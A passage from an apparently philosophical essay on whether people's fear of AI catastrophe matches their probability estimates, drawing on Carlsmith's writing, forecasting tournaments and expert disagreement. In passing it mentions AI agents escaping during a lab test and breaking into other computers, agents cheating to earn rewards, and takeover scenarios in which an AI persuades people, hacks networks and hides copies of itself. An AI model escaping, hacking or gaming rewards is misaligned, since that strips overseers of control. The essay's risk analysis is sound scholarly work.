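Fritz's comparison with coherent credences counts against the first premise. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made a mistake, even though everybody has a mistake like this somewhere among their beliefs. Several epistemologists, including Richard Feldman and Declan Smithies, have defended requirements that people can't fully meet. Saying that someone falls short of such a standard needn't mean blaming them. Fritz leaves open how much the standard should count when it conflicts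 with other standards.

This is a good reply to the general principle, but it helps less with fear than it might seem to. Probability theory determines exactly what coherent credences would be, but there is no such formula for fear. And if D'Arms is right that thinking something dangerous means thinking it merits fear, the standard for fear depends partly on what human fear is like. It would be strange if that standard drew distinctions finer than anyone could feel. It might not require someone to be more afraid at 3% than at 2%, but it could still require them to be noticeably more afraid at 20% than at 1%.

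The experiments don't show that people are incapable of that, because people's first reaction to a number is a poor guide to what they could do with more thought. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants saw only a single probability of an imaginary shock. People who chose between real shocks took the odds into account about as well as they do with money, and volunteers in the snake game came to feel changes in the odds with practice. Judgments about extinction changed a lot after people read one short paragraph about the future.

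A woman who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% can make a comparison that Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants could not. She can imagine learning, from evidence she trusts, that the chance is really 1%. If she expects to feel great relief, her fear is probably following the odds to some extent. If she expects to feel just as afraid, she has some reason to think her fear is responding to something else, such as a film she once saw or her opinion of the people who run AI companies.

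## Joe Carlsmith's essay: when feelings lag behind estimates

A woman who is calm about AI can imagine the systems she expects in ten years and ask whether she will still be calm when she is using them. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that if she expects to be frightened then, she should look hard at why she isn't frightened now, because her calm may be a mistake. He thinks he made the same mistake himself.

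Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI in 2013, at something like a picnic, from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the researcher didn't laugh. Carlsmith later read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but he felt very little. Nuclear war made him picture charred cities, and a pandemic made him picture body bags. For AI he had only tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. Someone passing through the Institute's kitchen late one night suggested "whirling knives" when he asked how to imagine AI killing everyone.

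Carlsmith became more afraid around the beginning of 2023, when new chatbots came out. This bothers him because he had expected them. He knew that language models were improving fast and had no theory of why they would stop, yet some part of him was still surprised when he tried one. A few months later he opened a paper about 25 software characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself becoming more confident that he was living in a simulation too, although a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he'd see something like this. He also had a nightmare in which a new AI system wrote everyone in the room an impossibly well-informed message, and he thought, "it's just like they said," although he was one of the people who had been saying it.

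### What 5% implied

Carlsmith also finds a mistake in his own numbers. His 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe included a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070. The catastrophe can't happen without the systems, so his estimate for a world that has them was 5/65, or about 8%. This meant that if he faced machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. When he thought about that situation, he expected to be "More than 8% scared".

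If he had expected to put the risk at 20% once such machines existed, his estimate in 2021 should have been at least 65% × 20%, or 13%. He published an estimate of 5% and more than doubled it soon after.

His other example concerns GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for a future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be

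(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away and she doesn't feel much about it. So she guesses that she would be at 20% if it turned out scary smart and at 10% otherwise, which gives 18%. Then the model comes out, it is as clever as she expected, and she finds herself at 50%.

Carlsmith points out that someone could make money from her. She would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe (ignoring the difficulty of collecting) if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. This looks like a good deal because she expects the ticket to be worth only $20 to her by then. But if GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she will think the ticket is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. People can refuse such bets, as one reader of the essay commented, but the mistake hurts them even if nobody offers a bet. Someone who decides how much safety research to do on the basis of 18%,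 and later thinks the figure should have been 42%, will probably wish she had done more.

### Which changes of mind to expect

A rational person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move, though many people believe she can't. If she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, she is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her slightly more confident. The 1% chance that it will send her from 99% to zero balances that likely rise. Only the average of her possible future credences has to equal her present one.

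This limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose a man puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that he will one day put it at 10%. Even if his credence fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 2%, twice his current estimate. So the chance that he will ever reach 10% can be at most one in ten. In general, a credence should have at most a 1 in x chance of growing x-fold.

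The rule constrains people with very low estimates the most. Anyone who shares Thorstad's estimate of one in five million should think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Carlsmith also imagines a skeptic who will stay below one in a thousand until *Nature* publishes a paper making the case for catastrophe. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand. He admits that the rule becomes silly when the numbers are tiny enough. Someone pestered into giving odds that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and, a second later, one in 10^40. That ten-billion-fold increase is hardly evidence of a serious mistake, because neither number meant much.

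Falls are less restricted, as another commenter noticed. A woman at 5% could be up to 96% confident that she will later drop to 1%, if she would become certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. So expecting to calm down doesn't cast doubt on a frightened person's present fear, but a calm person who fully expects to become very frightened needs to explain why she is calm now.

She may be able to explain a small increase. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You are also 80% sure that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your chance of dying to 10%. That is the most predictable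 worry the rule allows, since 10% is 1.25 times 8%, and the chance of such an increase can be at most 1/1.25, or 80%. Similarly, someone who thinks that very advanced AI is likely but not certain, and that it would pose a small risk that is hard to assess in advance, should expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches. But the missing sign would only raise her estimate to 10%, so it can't explain a rise to 50%.

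Other skeptics should mostly expect to become less worried. Carlsmith compares them to a scientist who doesn't believe in God and should become very slightly more confident every moment that God fails to appear in a tower of flames. Skeptics about AI should likewise expect comforting evidence, such as a slump in progress, better ways of looking inside models, or no sign that systems cheat to earn their rewards. What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 is plainly such a sign, so anyone who was counting on seeing none should be more worried than before.

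Carlsmith once heard someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Carlsmith objects that evidence doesn't work like that. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's June 2023 podcast *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, he said that the lack of disasters so far reassured him very little, because the argument was always about systems above some threshold of ability. That is a fair reply, but it means worriers need to name something else that would reassure them before AI reaches that threshold. The skeptic's list of reasons for comfort is a reasonable place to start.

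### From credence to fear

All of this concerns credences, and no theorem shows that fear must behave the same way. Carlsmith's rule supports criticizing someone's calm only if we also assume that the evidence itself will make her more afraid and that it will warrant the fear. If both are true and she already expects the evidence, she has most of her grounds for fear today and is calmer than they warrant.

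Fear can also grow just because a result is getting closer, as in Fritz's example of waiting for news of surgery. So a person who expects dangerous AI in twenty years may be calmer today than they will be later without making a mistake. This excuse doesn't help Carlsmith much, because the chatbots that frightened him weren't the dangerous systems, and he says they hardly changed his explicit beliefs about when those systems would arrive.

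If fear grows with the square root of probability, as in the illustrative rule used earlier, the person in the boat should have a fear of about 28 out of 100 now. At the one-mile point, she has an 80% chance of being at about 32 and a 20% chance of being at zero, which averages about 25. Her fear should therefore fall slightly on average as she learns more, even though her average credence stays the same. Under this rule, someone who expects news about AI to leave her more afraid on average has even less justification.

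Fear of AI also often changes from day to day. Carlsmith writes that on some days he can't see how things could go well, while on others the story of AI systems deceiving everyone and rising up together sounds "pretty specific" to him. A commenter on the essay cites a result by Augenblick (2021) that shows how much of this movement evidence could justify. If you square each change in a rational person's credence and add up the squares, the expected total is at most p × (1 − p), where p is the credence she starts with. (The same quantity predicted people's stress in the guessing game with the snakes.) For someone who starts at 10%, the total should average no more than 0.09 over her whole life, but a single swing from 10% to 50% adds 0.16.

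So a person who makes that swing every week can't be following the evidence. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to hold only some of their evidence in mind at once. If so, the person's dread on Tuesday may fit what she was thinking about that day but could be too strong given everything she knows. She would do better to look at how afraid she is over a month, and to remember on bad days the considerations that struck her on good days.

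### The frightened passenger

Carlsmith raises an objection to trusting one's future fear. Suppose you have a phobia of flying and know that once you board, you'll think the plane much more likely to crash, but you shouldn't raise your estimate now. He replies that when to trust your future self is a judgment call, but he generally trusts his own about AI because he will have a lot more data by then. He also trusts people who are close to something to understand what it amounts to. For example, a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means in a way that a journalist with an accurate count may not.

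Neither reply quite works for what happened to him in 2023. The passenger learns nothing about crashes by boarding the plane, but if Carlsmith really had expected the new chatbots, he didn't learn much by using them either. Consistency requires his earlier and later reactions to agree, but he could make them agree by distrusting either the earlier calm or the later fear. The soldier is a better example, but although he knows more than the journalist about how terrible a casualty is, he doesn't know more about how many there will be. Seeing a danger up close can show people that their fear was too weak for the harm, but it doesn't give them a reason to raise the probability of that harm from 20% to 50%.

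The podcast's host raised a similar point, asking why being impressed with a chatbot should make anyone think AI is more dangerous. Carlsmith answered that a more capable AI is also more capable of doing harm. He allowed that progress on safety could have outweighed this, but he didn't think he was seeing enough of it.

A better way to choose between the calm and the fear is to check how often each has been right. The passenger has been terrified on many flights and has landed safely every time. Carlsmith's calm had a poor record. For years he found it hard to imagine that people would one day simply talk to AI systems and be understood, and then it happened. These failures were all about what AI would be able to do, so they discredit calm that comes from feeling that such machines belong in science fiction. They are weak evidence against the calm of someone who always found the machines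 easy to imagine but thinks they will do as they're told.

To his credit, Carlsmith applies his rule in both directions. If he meets a superhuman AI and finds that it isn't so frightening, he will take that as a sign that he is missing something now. But he also notices that people get used to things quickly. When an AI does something that once sounded alarming, you are still in the same apartment and your back still hurts, so it is easy to conclude, with no better information than the panicking passenger had, that this can't be what you were afraid of.

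### Feelings that resist judgment

Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists against a person's own judgment. The passenger's fear is a standard example, since her hands sweat even though she sincerely believes that the flight is safe. Carlsmith had the opposite problem, because he judged that there was a serious danger and stayed calm. Calm may not strictly be an emotion, but his was a response to arguments he had followed closely, so it could be the wrong response. It was also less persistent than a phobia, which can survive a hundred safe flights, and it began to fade within months of his trying the new systems.

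When a feeling and a judgment conflict, either may be wrong. A mother might check a babysitter's references, believe he is reliable, and still feel uneasy whenever she leaves the house. Perhaps she is just an anxious person, or perhaps she has noticed something about him that she can't put into words.

Carlsmith used to take his calm as a sign that he might not really believe the arguments about AI risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that gut feelings evolved to track real dangers such as tigers, while a lot of intellectual talk serves to show which group you belong to. So if you accept an argument and feel nothing, you may only be playing along with your friends. He still thinks that such a mismatch is a reason to pause, and that people who urge you to ignore your gut may be trying to get past your defenses. But he now gives less weight to the feeling that AI risk is unreal.

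Carlsmith seems right to discount feelings that lag behind his estimates. Fear evolved to respond to dangers such as tigers and may well do that reliably, but none of our ancestors met a superhuman machine. People also feel calm about other things that are certain or very likely to happen. Nearly everyone lives as if they will never die, but that is no evidence about whether medicine can prevent death. Grace remarked that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. One commenter on the essay remembered believing early in 2020 that COVID would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, and emailing the university to ask for remote classes, yet still being shocked when it closed its classrooms.

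These examples show that calm is weak evidence of safety, but not that it is evidence of danger, since people in 1935 also felt calm about many wars that never happened. Some people have the opposite feeling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Another commenter had found human extinction intuitively likely since childhood, because if humans went on to settle billions of star systems, everyone alive today would be absurdly special. The argument about AI later supplied a cause for the extinction this person already expected.

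Carlsmith suggests imagining future systems in detail so that feelings can respond before the systems exist, even though any particular story about them will almost certainly be wrong. He warns that dwelling on doom isn't good for everyone. Imagining the systems can correct a calm that comes from having no picture of them. But the shock experiments suggest that a vivid picture can frighten people whatever the probability, so it is best to settle on an estimate first and use the picture only to check whether one feels anything about the estimate. If the old estimate was far too low, he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to raise it slowly to look consistent.

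### Since 2023

OpenAI has since released models named GPT-6. Before that, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. The figure has no end date and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it can't be compared exactly with the earlier 5%, but it doesn't look very different from his revised estimate of more than 10%. He did say that he had become more pessimistic, because of his own work rather than a new model. He had spent much of a year writing out the most promising plan he knew for making superhuman AI safe, and concluded that it came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

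When Carlsmith was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, he wrote that part of him was excited but another part "feels heavier". He was thinking about catastrophe, but also about whether AI systems can be wronged and who should decide what they are like, so this feeling doesn't simply reflect his estimate of the risk.

The move also tests his trust in his future self. He acknowledged that his new colleagues and his shares in the company might distort his views, but didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his later conclusions. If he becomes calmer at Anthropic, he will have to ask whether he has learned something or has just got used to the place. In a more recent essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith asks people who find the risk silly what would change their minds, and what they would then think of slowing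 AI down. He wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they could slow down if stronger evidence came in. Someone who isn't worried today but thinks she might be in five years can agree with this before she feels any fear.

For some people, the break-in at Hugging Face made AI risk feel real, as chatbots had for Carlsmith. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account by someone at an organization that works on AI safety. The writer had put p(doom) at 5 to 15% "in a kind of emotional vibes way", but found it ridiculous that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory test. After the incident, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default path, though one that society will more likely than not avoid. This account differs from Carlsmith's in two ways. The old figure was a report of a feeling, so there was no separate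 estimate for the feeling to lag behind. The writer was also surprised by the incident, which makes at least some of the new fear a response to evidence. If a reader had already thought such an escape quite likely, it would be harder to justify tripling their estimate when it happened.

Others have moved in the same direction. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* describes feeling "pretty shaken" by an outside report on the break-in. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects much worse incidents if companies keep up this pace without giving safety more priority. But *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a fall from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years, again as a feeling more than a calculation. Someone at 5% could have thought a fall of that size very likely all along.

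Public worry has fluctuated too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to enthusiasm. He regretted the change because the technology hadn't become any safer. By September the alarm was back. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of conversation about it absurd and irresponsible. Both judgments can be right, because a fear can be reasonable and still be out of proportion to the danger.

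Some skeptics haven't changed their minds. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superhuman machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. If he expected models as capable as today's and thought they would tell us little about superintelligence, his calm passes Carlsmith's test, because nothing has happened that should have changed his mind. The test would be stricter if he said now what he expects the next few generations of models to be unable to do, and how worried he would be if they did it.

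## Forecasters who disagree: fear without an agreed probability

Carlsmith and Newport have watched the same models come out, but only one of them is frightened. Experts are similarly split, and their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice tested whether informed people would agree if they had time to argue and a reason to listen to one another.

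### Two attempts to agree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. In the write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute, the main question is the probability that AI will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

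Nobody can check these answers until 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts (only five people). This doesn't necessarily mean that better judges are less worried. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they could predict one another, and as Hadshar points out, they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

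Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants partly blamed the format. Replies could take more than a week, and most teammates were anonymous and left hasty notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

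The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people and much more discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with even that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun taking more notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

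Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of intellectual work. They differed about what would happen next. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

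The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics said real demonstrations would sway them more than theory would. The Hugging Face break-in is a related kind of demonstration, though the agents there weren't trying to survive.

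The skeptics were worried too. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a collapse in human well-being, their median forecast was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Newer estimates

The most cited figure for AI researchers comes from a large 2023 survey on the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the question, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People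 who come to such an event are probably more worried than most.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported estimates of that risk from 241 language models made by 33 developers. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human forecasters did not reach this level of agreement. However, language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.

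| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
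| Language models, 2026 | The same | No date | 10% |

Some of the differences come from the wording. The researchers' question counts a future in which billions of people live on permanently under the control of machines, but the institute's questions do not. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Readers might mistake this for an estimate of extinction. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, but even so, the experts can't have had anything like extinction in mind. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about another event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10%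 of the world's population.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the probability of doom as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and under 0.01% for LeCun. Definitions of doom vary across the list, but no plausible difference in definition could explain estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

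### Moving toward the other side

Philosophers who study disagreement often start with an example from David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each share is $43 while the other calculates $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident just because the answer is their own. By the same reasoning, a skeptic and a worrier who each think the other is as likely to be right as they are should both move toward the middle, though it isn't obvious where the middle is.

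Suppose a woman trusts two forecasters equally, one at 0.4% and the other at 20%. She can average the probabilities:

(0.4% + 20%) / 2 = 10.2%

Or she can average the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. The first estimate is odds of 1 to 249, and the second is odds of 1 to 4:

√(249 × 4) ≈ 31.6

Odds of 1 to 31.6 are a probability of about 3.1%, so two reasonable ways of averaging the forecasts give probabilities that differ by more than a factor of three.

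The ordinary average is right if she thinks that one forecaster has read the evidence correctly and has no idea which. She then gives 20% and 0.4% equal chances of being the right figure, which makes 10.2%. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if she thinks both are wrong, one too high and the other too low by a similar factor. This seems closer to how people usually think about experts who disagree, but tiny numbers can change the result a lot. If the skeptic had said 0.0004%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the average of the log-odds would fall to 0.1%. People are also bad at stating tiny numbers. As a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

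Taking the median avoids choosing between these averages, but when forecasters are split into two groups, the median depends heavily on who takes part. If the two groups' estimates in the 2023 project didn't overlap, adding one skeptic would have made the overall median the highest skeptical estimate, while adding one worried forecaster would have made it the lowest worried estimate.

Under the illustrative square-root rule, where extinction merits a fear of up to 100, the skeptic's 0.4% merits a fear of about 6 and the worrier's 20% a fear of about 45. Someone who averages the two probabilities should have a fear of about 32, and someone who averages the log-odds should have a fear of about 18. Either way, the disagreement should make the skeptic much more afraid and the worrier less afraid.

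Whether superforecasters and experts should revise their estimates toward each other depends on whether each group has reason to think the other has worse judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) offers some evidence, because 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. But experts were more overoptimistic than superforecasters about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation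 with their estimates of long-term risk.

Neither side has much ground for dismissing the other. The superforecasters' misses on AI weaken the case for staying calm because progress is slow, and their own estimates of the risk depend considerably on that pace. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AI that could fully substitute for human labor arrived by 2070, more than four times the same group's estimate without that assumption. But the two sides mainly disagree about whether such AI would kill anyone, and the misses provide little evidence about that.

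### Holding one's view, or holding several

Other philosophers think people may sometimes stand firm. If one of Christensen's friends has checked the sum three times and the other has had four glasses of wine, they aren't equally reliable. A person can also stand firm because she has examined the other side's reasons and found them poor. A skeptic might say that the extinction of large mammals is a weak analogy because mammoths didn't design the humans who hunted them. A worrier might answer that a slowly changing world is a poor guide to an invention that could speed up invention itself.

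If both forecasters keep their estimates, one will have a fear of 6 and the other a fear of 45. Some philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one credence, in which case both fears could be warranted. If it supports only one, at least one forecaster is much too calm or much too frightened, and how confident each one is doesn't help us tell which.

She might also decline to pick a number and say only that the chance is between 0.4% and 20%. Many forecasters are similarly unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers many questions about AI progress, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for roughly half of the total variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other half. With only a range, no single strength of fear would be right. Mild but noticeable worry would fit the bottom of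 the range and dread would fit the top, and nobody could fairly call either a mistake. Indifference or constant terror would still be a mistake.

The drawback of a range is that it has to exclude some forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and a range from LeCun's figure to his would permit almost any fear. So someone who uses a range still has to decide whose judgment counts, and she will need the same reasons she would need to choose a single number.

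### Why disagreement isn't calming

Expert disagreement about a danger can support worry, though people sometimes find it reassuring. On Fritz's Suspension Threshold, worry is warranted when it would be rational to keep an open mind about a bad outcome, and disagreement among good judges is often a reason to keep an open mind.

Disagreement among forecasters can warrant worry in some people and weaken fear in others. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance that AI wipes people out at 0.38% and has, until now, simply believed it won't happen. He learns that people as accurate as he is put the chance at 3%, or 20%, and that they can state his arguments as well as he can. It may no longer be rational for him to treat the matter as closed, and if it isn't, he has a new reason to worry. Someone who was nearly sure of doom would move in the other direction, from something like dread toward worry.

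Disagreement is a reason for uncertainty only when the dissenters have good judgment. People who are convinced that Bigfoot exists don't give anyone else a reason to be unsure. The disagreement about AI is different because it divides people with similar training and records. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason to doubt that humanity can identify and manage the danger accurately. Hinton could equally be the one who is wrong, in which case the mistake would be a harmful scare rather than a catastrophe. Someone who can't tell which of them is wrong is in much the same position as a patient waiting for test results, and it is normal to worry in that position.

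### Numbers without a method

One can object that all this averaging treats guesses as measurements. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found calculations of probabilities and thresholds throughout. They argue that such figures carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" that a careful description with stated limits would lack. They also found that the figures rested on assumptions hardly anyone had tested, such as that greater computing performance will produce consciousness, or that AI will keep improving regardless of the supply of chips, money or political support. They conclude that such futures are better called "wishful worries" than plausible paths that policymakers must prioritize.

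The forecasting exercises give some reason to doubt people's stated probabilities. If asking for odds instead of percentages can make the public's answers a million times smaller, those answers measure very little. Experts probably do better, but nobody has repeated the test on them. In the 2023 project, participants on both sides expected a change of mind among their peers to be one of the events that would change their own minds most. That may be sensible, since peers may have learned something, but it could also mean that people take their estimates from their friends.

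If there is no method for choosing between 1% and 20%, there is also none for choosing between the levels of fear that suit them. Much of people's criticism of one another's fears would then have no basis, whether they were calling a skeptic too calm or a worrier hysterical.

This is a good argument against precision, but it doesn't show that these fears are "wishful worries". Bareis and colleagues themselves say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, which leaves open how likely they are. The mother in Armitage's example, whose son is at war, can't put a number on the danger either, and her worry is reasonable. Evidence can also support a comparison without supporting a figure. Agents that break into other companies' computers are more worrying than agents that don't, whatever probability of catastrophe we started with.

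The untested assumptions also matter less than they first seem to. The argument for catastrophe doesn't require machines to be conscious, since a system that pursues the wrong goal could do harm without feeling anything. Bareis and colleagues make a stronger case about chips and money. Thorstad, one of the few authors they commend, points to physical limits on computing and falling returns from research. These limits must eventually constrain AI, but progress up to 2025 was faster than either group in the tournament expected. The review also leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't contain every scientific view, and that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere too.

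### Popular reasons for calm

Swoboda and colleagues examine three arguments, common in the press, for skepticism about AI catastrophe. They restate each as premises and a conclusion and find all three inadequate. If they are right, these arguments don't settle the forecasters' disagreement.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. Interest in present harms has held steady or grown. They think ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI better than alarm does, and that it explains the surge of alarm too. Like the argument about a finite pool of worry, this one wouldn't affect whether fear fits the danger, even if it were sound.

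According to the second argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or foolish, so it is enough to work on those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is either false or empty. Researchers might create a danger together even though none of them acted unreasonably. If a defender insists that failing to foresee this is also a human failing, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the claim no longer distinguishes AI from other technologies. Tracing the danger to people also gives no reason to fear it less, just as a passenger is no safer because the fault lies with the pilot rather than the plane.

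The remaining argument does concern the size of the danger. Before a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources and weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these steps. Steven Pinker says people should simply not build a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly worthless, because a superintelligence could persuade people, break into networks and hide copies of itself. Their argument is too hasty, because they infer these powers largely from defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task. Great ability doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position. The best chess player in the world will lose to a decent amateur if she starts with only a king and a pawn. Their case about the first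 checkpoint is better. Developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined it.

The checkpoints are more reassuring if they fail independently. If there are five chances to stop, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. But if the same commercial rivalry would lead people to ignore every one, the chance stays near 50%. So the argument is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but not to stop worrying.

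The tournament's skeptics had better arguments than these. Hadshar reports that they stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places and how little an AI would gain from doing so. This seems a strong point against literal extinction, but it does much less to rule out a permanent loss of control, which wouldn't require killing everyone.

### How much evidence is enough

Even a person who has settled on a credence may wonder whether it is high enough to justify what she feels. In *Encroachment on Emotion*, Fritz (2022) describes Robin, whose evidence supports an 80% credence that her cousin has wronged her. Learning more about the cousin might change that credence, but it won't settle whether 80% is enough to justify anger.

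Some philosophers think that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is at stake for the believer. They call this *pragmatic encroachment*, and Fritz extends it to emotions. In one example, Ximena and Yuri both see a photograph their friend Zahra posted with a caption strongly suggesting that she has just got engaged. Both want to be engaged, and both feel envious. But Yuri has promised to plan Zahra's engagement party and is about to book an expensive riverboat with a high cancellation fee, so he ought to check first. Defenders of encroachment can say that Ximena is justified in believing that Zahra is engaged and that Yuri, with the same evidence, isn't. Fritz argues that they should then also say that Ximena's envy is warranted and Yuri's is premature.

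His main support is a principle he calls *Coordination*. At least some emotions are warranted only if the person feeling them would also be justified in believing that the emotion's conditions hold. For example, it makes little sense to resent Wallace while keeping an open mind about whether he has done anything wrong. So if high stakes can undermine the belief, they can undermine the resentment too.

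Worry, unlike resentment, suits someone who hasn't made up their mind, and Fritz leaves open whether encroachment applies to worry and fear. If it does, high stakes would plausibly leave more room for worry rather than less, as they did when Liz bet her home. An official who must decide whether to license a powerful new model might then be warranted in worrying, while her retired neighbor, who has the same evidence but nothing to decide, could simply believe that all will be well.

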